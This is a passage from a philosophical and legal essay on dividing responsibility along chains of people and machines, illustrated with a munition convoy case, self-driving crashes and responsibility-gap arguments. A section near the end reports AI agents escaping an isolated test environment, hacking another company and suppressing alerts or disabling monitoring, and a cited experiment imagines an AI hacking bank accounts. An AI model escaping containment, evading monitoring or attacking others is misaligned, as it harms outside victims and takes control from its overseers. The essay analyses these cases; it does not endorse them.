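Unlike the argument about Dan, this condition does not depend on an earlier fault, and it can be met before anything goes wrong. It comes from the theory of guidance control, which requires that the process behind an action be the person's own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how they decide, and cannot blame it for the result. A commander who knowingly relies on a classifier is in much the same position, except that the commander may not understand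 the classifier as well as people understand coins.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would need to consider before using one. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff can deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. They add that people who depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results, regardless of the regulations.

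Their position on that feeling is not quite consistent. Under the definition, it is enough that a person could understand that others may blame them. Yet they say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own. On the stricter reading, a developer could help to take a weapon out of human control by refusing to accept responsibility for it.

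It would be absurd to excuse developers because they don't feel responsible, but their indifference is a warning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. A developer who doesn't feel responsible will probably not be motivated to prevent it. Designers and armies therefore have reason to insist on people who do feel responsible, while a court or an inquiry can blame people who should have felt responsible and did not.

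### Checking the system beforehand

Many airliners have a collision avoidance system that steers the plane away from nearby aircraft or tells the pilot how to do so. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but they may override it in some circumstances, for example if the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. If the system blocks an override that the pilot needs to make, the pilot cannot at that moment do what they ought to do.

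Van den Hoven argues that the pilot may still be responsible for the collision. Before flying, a pilot has a duty to check, or have someone else check, whether the system will let them meet their obligations. Van den Hoven calls this a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure one will be able to do one's other duties. A pilot who could have checked but didn't is responsible for being stuck, rather like Dan.

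Fischer and Tognazzini find a similar duty in Vargas's case of Paulina, who takes her two-year-old to a park in Florida and freezes in terror when an alligator attacks him. They are inclined to excuse her because she could not move. But they think that if she is responsible, it is because she did not find out about the local wildlife before the trip.

Nobody can check everything, so a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them was careless, responsibility may trace back to that person rather than to the pilot. The duty to check also gives designers a duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult.

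In the convoy case, an operator should find out before 06:00 whether recalling the munition will be possible, and the commander should ask how the classifier handles buses. If the ministry has hidden the test report, a commander who asks and gets a false answer has met this duty. A commander who never asks has a weaker defense, even if the ministry would have lied. We can hardly say that asking would have saved the passengers, but the commander did not know the question would be useless and had a duty to ask it.

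Such duties achieve little if nobody knows who has them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in the cars they buy. Some thought that drivers could not realistically learn to supervise these features and should not bear the responsibility at this stage. The group was small, but examiners see what new drivers know about their cars.

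### Scoring the people in the chain

Engineers would like a way to tell how well a system meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an "evaluation cascade", which scores each person on a six-point scale, apparently from 0 to 5, for four aspects:

- A: how far they exert operational control
- B: how far they are involved
- C: how well they understand the system and can use it
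- D: how well they understand their moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, the evaluator takes the highest score that anyone achieves. Then the evaluator goes through the aspects in order and keeps the lower of the current score and the result so far. The final score is therefore the lowest of the four highest scores:

final score = min(highest A, highest B, highest C, highest D)

The order makes no difference to the final score, but it shows where a system first falls short. In the paper's example, a car that either a person or its software can drive scored 5 for control, 4 for involvement and 2 for each of the other aspects, so its final score was 2, the lowest of these.

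They credit the cascade to *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), but that paper does not contain it. The paper assesses the tracing condition in words, person by person.

Suppose an army uses munitions that an operator can steer and recall by radio. The developer knows exactly how the munitions' classifier fails but thinks its use is the army's problem. The operator feels fully responsible for every strike but doesn't know that the classifier confuses buses with trucks. The scores below are invented.

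| Aspect | Developer | Operator | Highest | Lowest so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: operational control | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: involvement | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C: understanding of the system | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding of own responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The munition scores 4 out of 5, twice the car's score, although nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe nearly the same situation, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition and that there is arguably a responsibility gap. The cascade misses this gap because it combines one person's knowledge with another's acceptance of responsibility.

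The remedy is to combine each person's scores before comparing people. The developer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, and the operator scores 1 and 5. Each person's combined score is the lower of the two, so both get 1. The highest combined score is therefore 1, and the munition's final score falls from 4 to 1. The army could raise it by telling the operator about the errors with buses, or by making the developer responsible for how the classifier performs in use.

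Operational control is also a problem. If nobody can send commands to the munition after launch, every human scores 0 for control during the flight, so the final score is 0 however well the commander understands the weapon. Yet Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that meaningful human control does not require any person to have operational control. In the car example, they seem to count the software's control, which avoids a final score of 0 but gives a machine a score in a test meant for people.

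### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to intervene if the system failed. According to Calvert and colleagues, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, and 1.3 seconds before the collision it determined that the car needed to brake. But emergency braking was disabled, and the system was not designed to alert the driver that braking was necessary. The driver was distracted and reacted less than a second before the impact.

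Calvert and colleagues compare this crash with the 2016 Tesla crash and a May 2018 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. They argue that in all three, the driver should have known that others might hold them responsible, but could not properly judge the system's abilities or their own ability to step in. The companies understood the limits of their systems but did not fully see themselves as responsible, and many companies in the industry used disclaimers to protect themselves. So nobody met both parts of the tracing condition. These cars could still score well on the cascade, because the companies had the knowledge and the drivers had reason to feel responsible.

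The claim about the companies is the weaker part of this analysis. A disclaimer shows what a company's lawyers want a court to believe, but its engineers may have felt differently.

In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

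Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, calls the position of such a driver a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for something they had little ability to control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Uber driver only partly fits this description. The driver had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, and could have foreseen that looking away might lead to a crash. We can trace responsibility back to the choice to look away, much as we do with Dan. It would be harder to blame a driver who had tried to pay attention but drifted off after hours in which nothing happened.

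But Uber's decisions are at least as easy to trace. The company relied on one person's attention while the car's emergency braking was off. Psychologists had known since at least the 1940s that people are bad at monitoring for long periods, so Uber could have foreseen that a safety driver would sometimes miss something. If there was unfairness, it lay less in blaming the driver than in treating only the driver as having a criminal case to answer.

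The operator in the convoy case had less control than the Uber driver, because the driver could brake but nobody could recall the munition after launch. Elish's term would fit much better if the operator had asked about buses before the launch and received a false answer, and prosecutors had then charged only the operator for pressing the button.

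## Measuring each person's causal contribution along a chain

Tracing can link the passengers' deaths to the operator, the commander, the developer and the ministry, but it provides no way to compare their contributions. A court needs that comparison to divide compensation, and an army needs it to decide which step to change.

### How far back causes go

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. All four people in the convoy case pass, at least if better training would have taught the classifier to recognise buses. The mechanic who got the bus running that morning and the enemy officer who sent the convoy also pass. The test has no limit on elapsed time or number of steps, so the operator's grandparents pass too.

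It also misses some causes. If two operators had each launched a munition and both munitions had hit the bus at the same moment, each operator could truthfully say that the passengers would have died anyway.

Courts also require a legal cause, often called a proximate cause. In *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc.* (2023), a case about an alleged design defect in a car, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington explained that legal causation rests on policy about how far the consequences of an act should extend. The limit is therefore partly a decision about fairness, which evidence about what happened cannot settle.

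Foreseeability is one such limit. People are generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have expected, which again raises Vargas's problem of how broadly to describe the harm. Another limit is what other people do later. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1985) that a later act normally breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. If an operator had recognised the bus on a video feed and steered the munition into it out of hatred, the operator would have caused the deaths, and the commander's approval would only have provided the opportunity.

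The actual launch was free and deliberate, but the operator did not know about the bus, so the launch does not break the causal chain back to the commander. Whether the commander's approval breaks the chain back to the developer depends on whether the commander knew about the classifier's errors with buses.

Carelessness is less likely to break the causal chain, because people are often careless in predictable ways. In a California case published on FindLaw, a family sued Daimler Trucks over their mother's death because the company had built a truck without an available system that warns the driver of a collision and can brake automatically. The trial court ruled for the company, reasoning that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, according to the law firm Bowman and Brooke. The appeal court reversed the ruling and left causation to a jury, because the evidence supported the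 view that some truck drivers will foreseeably hit the cars ahead.

### Can a machine's choice break the chain?

The munition selected the bus itself, after every human decision had been made. If a later choice can break the causal chain, why can't the munition's selection break it?

On Hart and Honoré's rule, a munition's choice can't break the causal chain, because the choice is neither human nor informed. A munition can't refuse or be blamed for not refusing, so if its choice broke the chain, the people behind it would no longer be responsible and nobody else would be either. Armies could then escape responsibility by buying weapons that make more of the choices.

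A machine's behaviour can still excuse people if it is extraordinary enough. Hart and Honoré also let an abnormal coincidence break the causal chain. If lightning had damaged a thoroughly tested munition and sent it thirty kilometres outside the area, the commander would have a good excuse. But mislabelling a bus is not an abnormal coincidence, since mislabelling things is the ordinary way for a classifier to fail.

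An AI agent that can describe its situation, plan an attack and carry it out is a harder case than a munition. Its choice might look deliberate and informed, so that only the word "human" in the rule would exclude it. Someone who thinks such agents could one day be responsible for what they do might want to drop that word. But until anyone can sensibly blame or punish an agent, the argument about armies also applies to the agent's makers.

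### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test allows only two answers, yes and no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a scale of responsibility from 0 to 1. They describe a situation using variables and equations for how some variables depend on others. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, we set one variable by hand and recalculate the rest.

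For the convoy case, let each variable be 1 if the following is true and 0 if it is not:

- M: the ministry permits these munitions near bus routes.
- D: the developer's training leaves the classifier unable to tell this bus from a truck.
- C: the commander approves the strikes.
- L: the operator launches.
- B: the bus is on the road.

The equation for the strike is then S = M × D × C × L × B. Changing any one factor from 1 to 0 prevents the strike.

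Chockler and Halpern count something as a cause if the outcome depends on it either as things stand or after some other changes. In an election that a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. So each of the 11 votes is a cause, though a weaker one than a vote in a real 6–5 win. A further condition ensures that the imagined changes only reveal a person's influence and don't create it. The score is:

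degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. Anyone who is not a cause scores 0.

| Person | k | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter for the winner, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter for the winner, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Voter for the winner, 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |
| Ministry, developer, commander or operator | 0 | 1 |
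| Silent reviewer, when two objections would have stopped the strike and nobody objected | 1 | 1/2 |
| Silent reviewer, when two objections would have stopped the strike and one colleague objected | 0 | 1 |

The developer scores as high as the operator, despite the two years between them. In this model, adding links to the chain does not reduce anyone's contribution as long as every link is necessary, so it does not support Leveringhaus's worry that each person in a long chain might contribute too little to be responsible. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, so four people can each score 1, and none of them can lower their score by blaming the other three.

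Contributions shrink when there are substitutes. Suppose the ministry has three reviewers for new weapons, and two objections would have stopped it from buying the munition. If all three stay silent, each scores 1/2, because one colleague would have had to object before another objection could matter. If one objects, each silent colleague's score rises to 1, since either could have supplied the second objection. That seems right, because it is worse to stay silent when a colleague has already objected and needs only one ally.

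A rule requiring five objections would lower the score of each silent reviewer on a large panel to 1/5. A ministry could therefore make its reviewers look less responsible by making it harder for them to stop anything. The scores are calculated under whatever rule is in place, so an assessment of responsibility would also have to consider who wrote the rule.

A low score can be a good sign in safety engineering, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose an army adds three safeguards, each able to protect a bus by itself: a person watching the video feed, a second classifier and a map of forbidden roads. If all three work, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the passengers' survival, and the passengers would still survive if any two failed.

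The model's obvious weakness in the convoy case is that the bus driver also scores 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal. Driving a bus along its usual route is normal, while approving strikes on that route presumably isn't. This would help to treat the driver's action as a background condition, but someone has to decide what counts as normal, and in a long war an army might come to see such strikes as routine.

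The scores also depend on which variables the model includes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, both are causes and each scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is no longer a cause. Suzy then scores 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy's accurate throw missed, and 1/2 if we don't. Lawyers for the developer and the commander could likewise choose different defensible models of the same strike to favor their clients.

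### Blame and the passing hours

So far everyone has been assumed to know the full situation, but nobody launching a munition does. Chockler and Halpern base blame on what a person believed before acting. For each situation the person thought possible, they multiply the person's degree of responsibility by the probability the person gave it, then add up the results. The degree of blame is therefore the responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given those beliefs.

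A firing squad of ten marksmen illustrates the difference between degree of responsibility and degree of blame. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which one is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

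Time matters because the longer a munition flies, the more can happen beneath it. Suppose the operator believes that there is a 1% chance in each hour that civilians will enter an area that is empty at launch, and that the munition will certainly strike them if they do. The figures are invented. The chance that civilians have entered after n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Hours in the air | Chance that civilians have entered |
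| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% |
| 24 | 21.4% |

If no strike can happen without the launch, these percentages are also the operator's degrees of blame. The percentages depend on how long the munition will search, so approving the attack the evening before does not raise the commander's percentage unless the delay makes the commander's information worse.

The calculation assumes that the hours are independent, so the chance that civilians come in the next hour is still 1% however many hours have passed without any. This is rarely true of real roads. If a bus passes at 11:40 every day, the risk is close to zero earlier in the morning and close to 100% in the hour when the bus passes. Uncertainty about the road also makes the hours dependent. An operator might think it equally likely that the road is closed, with no risk, or open, with a 2% risk each hour. The risk in the first hour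 is still 1%, but the risk over 24 hours is 19.2% instead of 21.4%, because each hour without civilians is some evidence that the road is closed.

The same calculation can include the classifier's reliability. If the munition strikes only one in ten of the groups of civilians that enter, the operator's figure for six hours falls from 5.9% to about 0.6%. The developer has to consider every flight, and over a hundred six-hour flights with the same risks, the chance of at least one such strike is about 45%. The developer has more reason than the operator to expect that the classifier will eventually kill someone, despite knowing less about any particular road.

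A person can also be wrong about the risk. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger is well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had. In the same way, a commander who never asks about buses can get a score of 0 only if we use the commander's actual beliefs. The model can calculate either figure, but choosing between them requires a judgement about what a commander ought to find out.

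This kind of blame depends on beliefs held before the act, so it is the same whether or not civilians come. That fits Khoury's view that results don't affect blame. The formula alone cannot support the view that the actual deaths make the operator more blameworthy.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They have no doubt that President Truman was, in their sense, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think a moral judgment of the bombing must also consider what else he could have done. The operator's 5.9% is likewise not a moral judgment, because it would be the same whether the operator hoped to kill civilians or dreaded it, and whether stopping the convoy would save a besieged town or achieve nothing.

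### How people actually assign blame

Psychologists have found that people's causal judgements depend on more than whether each person's act was necessary for the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people generally rated a cause close to the outcome as more important than one further back. But this effect almost disappeared in an experiment by Reuter and colleagues when only the earlier person had broken a rule.

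*How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments* (Engelmann and Waldmann, 2022) connects moral judgments of an agent to what people think the agent could have foreseen. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a University of Göttingen thesis, explains that when an action leads to harm through a chain, people can see the link between the action and the harm as weaker than when the action causes the harm directly. They then think the agent was less able to foresee the harm, and judge the agent more leniently.

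This leniency is sometimes reasonable, because extra steps can make the outcome less likely. If each of three steps follows the previous one with a probability of 90%, the whole sequence happens only about 73% of the time. But when operators nearly always launch what commanders approve, the extra step adds hardly any uncertainty, and the commander should not be judged more leniently because of it.

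Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments on chains that include an AI system, with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and it decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first experiment gave the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied who decided what:

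| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame seems to have depended most on who chose the crime. Closeness to the harm does not explain why blame changed across the three versions, because the AI did the hacking in all of them. The but-for test does not explain it either. In the first version, participants thought the losses depended about equally on the user and the AI, yet they gave the user 39 more points of blame than the AI.

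The third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles. Participants blamed the AIs in these stories, but they blamed humans more for the same acts. A person who decided to hack banks after an AI had told them to make money got about 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI got for the same decision. An AI that ordered a person to hack banks got 57 points, while a person who gave an AI that order got 87.

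Another 160 people read versions that included the system's developer. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about the same in both versions, which suggests that they would judge a developer who never tested a munition on buses almost as harshly as one who did and ignored the results. However, the user's instructions also differed between the two versions, so the comparison isn't clean. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

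The last experiment, also with 160 people, split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from about 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Intuitions that shift this easily are a poor measure of what anyone deserves. A ministry might similarly reduce the blame it receives by describing its munition as a sensor, a classifier and a guidance unit.

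All five experiments used stories about bank fraud, and participants gave ratings rather than making real decisions. The AI in the stories also broke the law to reach its goal, while the munition in the convoy case made a mistake. The results are better evidence about what influences people's judgments than about how much they would blame a commander.

Participants in such experiments can blame the machine, but nobody can collect damages from it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a study in which mock jurors divide fault twice, once with the AI as an option and once without it. The paper calls the shift in fault between the two divisions "blame leakage" and relates it to Elish's moral crumple zone.

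Better records of who contributed what would help with some of these questions. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on people who work with AI, discusses a framework that breaks a shared goal into smaller requirements and traces human and AI influence on each of them through a conversation. The framework's developers found that AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions that users don't always notice. The munition fits this pattern, because the commander set the direction and the classifier made the small decision that killed people. According to the position paper, however, a trace cannot determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who is responsible for harm. A perfect log of the flight would confirm what the commander and the classifier each contributed, but it would not settle whether the commander should have relied on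 the classifier.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

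Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was looking down with his foot on the accelerator, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention, as Tesla (2025) pointed out in a motion after the trial. The company also argued that no safety feature available at the time could have prevented the crash. Under this but-for argument, the design did not cause the death if a better design would not have prevented it.

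The plaintiffs replied that his carelessness was a predictable result of the design. Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, including this one, and it did little to make sure they were watching. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road and the SUV, and that a warning or braking at that point would have been early enough to prevent the crash or at least slow the car considerably.

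Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) refused to treat McGee as the only cause. The judge held that an injury can have several proximate causes if each is substantial, and that the plaintiffs had enough evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found both the defect and McGee's negligence to be legal causes. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

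Chockler and Halpern's formula would not produce these percentages. If either attentive driving or a timely warning would have prevented the crash, McGee and Tesla each score 1. The jury was dividing fault, so its shares had to add up to 100%. It gave McGee, who was closest to the crash, twice the share of Tesla, which had designed the system long before, but it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla on top of the company's share.

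The verdict also suggests that developers may not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the user. If a munition's developer can expect commanders to trust its labels too much, a commander's misplaced trust may not break the chain of causation, just as McGee's did not. Similarly, a commander who relies on an operator to stay alert for six hours could be unable to blame the operator's inattention.

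In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and since the verdict has settled several other cases over fatal crashes, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). In July 2026, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court to vacate the verdict and reject any legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal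 as pending.

### California's case against OpenAI

McGee was in the car, but no human told OpenAI's AI agents to hack into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents did so in July 2026, after escaping from what was supposed to be an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), he says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

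The suit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

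If the agents' choices broke the causal chain, OpenAI could argue that it only provided the opportunity for the attack. Bonta's claim of foreseeability leaves little room for that argument, because it implies that the agents' behaviour was the danger the company should have guarded against. It is still open to dispute how specific the foresight must be. OpenAI might have had reason to expect that an agent would attack some outside system, without having reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face. The broader description seems right, since the alleged fault is a failure to contain the agents, and containment should protect any company they might attack.

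Some of the evidence Boone describes is better evidence of a continuing danger than of what OpenAI should have expected in July. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after the attack, so they could support an order to change the company's practices, but to prove foreseeability the state will need to show what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before the agents got out.

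OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This complaint about fairness may have some merit, but it could hurt OpenAI's defence on foreseeability. If the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody foresaw it.

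## Whether autonomous weapons leave no one to blame

The Florida jury divided fault between a driver and a carmaker. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody is at fault. If they are right, the passengers' families in the convoy case could question everyone from the operator to the ministry and find nobody who deserves blame. This would be a gap in culpability, even if someone still had to explain the strike or pay compensation for it.

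### Machines that learn in use

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has unwritten instructions. People who burn down their houses with a normal candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

No manual can list everything that a machine will do if it keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars.

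Matthias argues that programmers lose control in several ways. They cannot read what a neural network has learned and can only test it from outside. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must allow them. Some programs evolve other programs, which puts a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product. A machine that moves around may fail where its maker cannot see it, so the maker may find out about the failure much later.

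The argument depends mainly on unpredictability, although the machine-written code adds a causal step and the late discovery adds a delay. In another of Matthias's examples, an elevator that has learned from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer would have the same excuse even if the operator were in the same building.

Only part of this applies to the munition. Its classifier finished training two years before the strike, so engineers could have tested the same software that was used in the strike.

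Matthias also describes a Mars accident that does not involve learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Why is the learning vehicle's fall a responsibility gap when this one is just an accident? He seems to worry that such cases will multiply as people rely on learning machines for tasks they cannot do without. That is a good reason to plan for them, but it does not show that they are a new kind of case.

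### Sparrow's process of elimination

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) quotes his main example, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

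Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander would be unfair, because the commander sent the aircraft but did not control its decision. The aircraft itself cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemies, so armies should not use such weapons. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the technology-ethics think tank IEET, restates this conclusion by saying that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

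The table separates the premises by what they depend on.

| Premise | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| People are responsible only for what they control. | A general view of responsibility |
| The programmer does not control what the weapon does in use. | Mainly unpredictability, but also the number of steps, since other people decide where to use it |
| The commander does not control which targets it attacks. | Unpredictability, and also time if the situation changes after the order |
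| The weapon cannot be responsible. | The nature of machines |
| Nobody else is responsible. | The number of people in the chain |
| In a just war, someone must be responsible for enemy deaths. | A view about the ethics of war |

A longer chain makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because Sparrow would have to rule out more people. In the convoy case, he would have to show that the ministry is not to blame, even though it could have kept these munitions away from bus routes.

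Sparrow thought that a responsibility gap arises when a weapon acts for reasons of its own, and that unpredictability alone is not enough. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, quotes him as saying that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict it, using it is like using long-range artillery. The officer who decides to fire is then responsible.

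By that standard, the strike on the bus leaves no responsibility gap, because the munition had no reasons of its own and only mislabelled an image. OpenAI's agents, which attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, are closer to what Sparrow had in mind.

Even Sparrow's aircraft has to fall within a narrow range, independent enough to relieve the commander of responsibility but not enough like a person to bear any itself. Himmelreich calls such things "merely minimal agents", which can decide and act but cannot be responsible. He notes that animals would also qualify. If someone releases a vicious dog in a playground, we blame that person, although the dog chooses whom to bite.

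### Landmines and weapons that select

Landmines can kill longer after they are placed than almost any other weapon. A soldier who buries one beside a village path may have died of old age by the time it kills a child, yet few people would say that nobody was to blame for the death. This suggests that a long delay does not remove blame. Some mines switch themselves off after a set time, which limits the danger but does not excuse anyone for a death before then.

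A soldier who deploys an autonomous weapon, like someone who sets a tripwire, knows how the device works but not who will set it off, so not knowing who the victim would be is a poor excuse. Soldiers should not deploy a weapon where children walk if it cannot distinguish a child from a combatant.

The commander in the convoy case relied on the munition to distinguish trucks from buses, which is an excuse the soldier lacks. The strength of that excuse depends on the evidence that the munition could do so. The excuse is strong if careful tests showed one mistake in a million buses. But if nobody tested the classifier on buses, the commander had little more reason than the soldier to think that passing civilians would be safe.

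Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, argues that the greatest concern is about weapons that choose their own targets, attack rather than defend, kill people and use machine learning. The munition has all four of these features. Oimann argues that existing weapons have caused less concern because each lacks at least one. Israel's Iron Dome can destroy targets without human intervention, but it is defensive and shoots at rockets. A South Korean sentry gun can target people, but only in a fixed zone where it attacks whatever enters, rather like a minefield.

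### Control over a risk

Himmelreich denies the premise that the commander lacks control. On his definition, which borrows from Nozick, a commander controls whether an outcome happens if there is an order for which both of these hold in all relevantly similar situations:

- If the commander gives the order, the outcome happens.
- If the commander does not give it, the outcome does not happen.

The commander controlled whether a munition would be over the road searching for a target, but not whether it would strike this bus. The same approval would have led to a strike on a truck, or to no strike, if the traffic had been slightly different. Himmelreich calls the strike on a specific target a "particular outcome" and the broader result a "probabilistic outcome". He thinks control over the probabilistic outcome is enough to meet the control requirement for responsibility.

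He sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular strike.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular strike.

Someone who believes in tracing would reject the second claim, because on that view Dan is responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. Himmelreich rejects the third, holding that the commander is responsible for taking a risk with people's lives but not, strictly speaking, for the deaths of these passengers.

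This may sound like an evasion to the families, so Himmelreich offers a comparison. A killer operates a machine that randomly picks one of two captives and kills that person. The killer controls whether a captive dies but not which one. Nobody would excuse the killer for that reason. We can still say that the killer is responsible for the victim's death, because control over the broader outcome helps make that true.

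The killer wants someone to die, but the commander does not want to hit a bus. Himmelreich therefore adds a case in which a commander sends rangers to save an injured climber on a mountain, and both the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander must answer for the decision to take the risk, but is blameworthy only if that decision was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich applies the same reasoning to Sparrow's aircraft, treating the chance that a weapon will choose to do wrong as one more risk that a commander decides to take.

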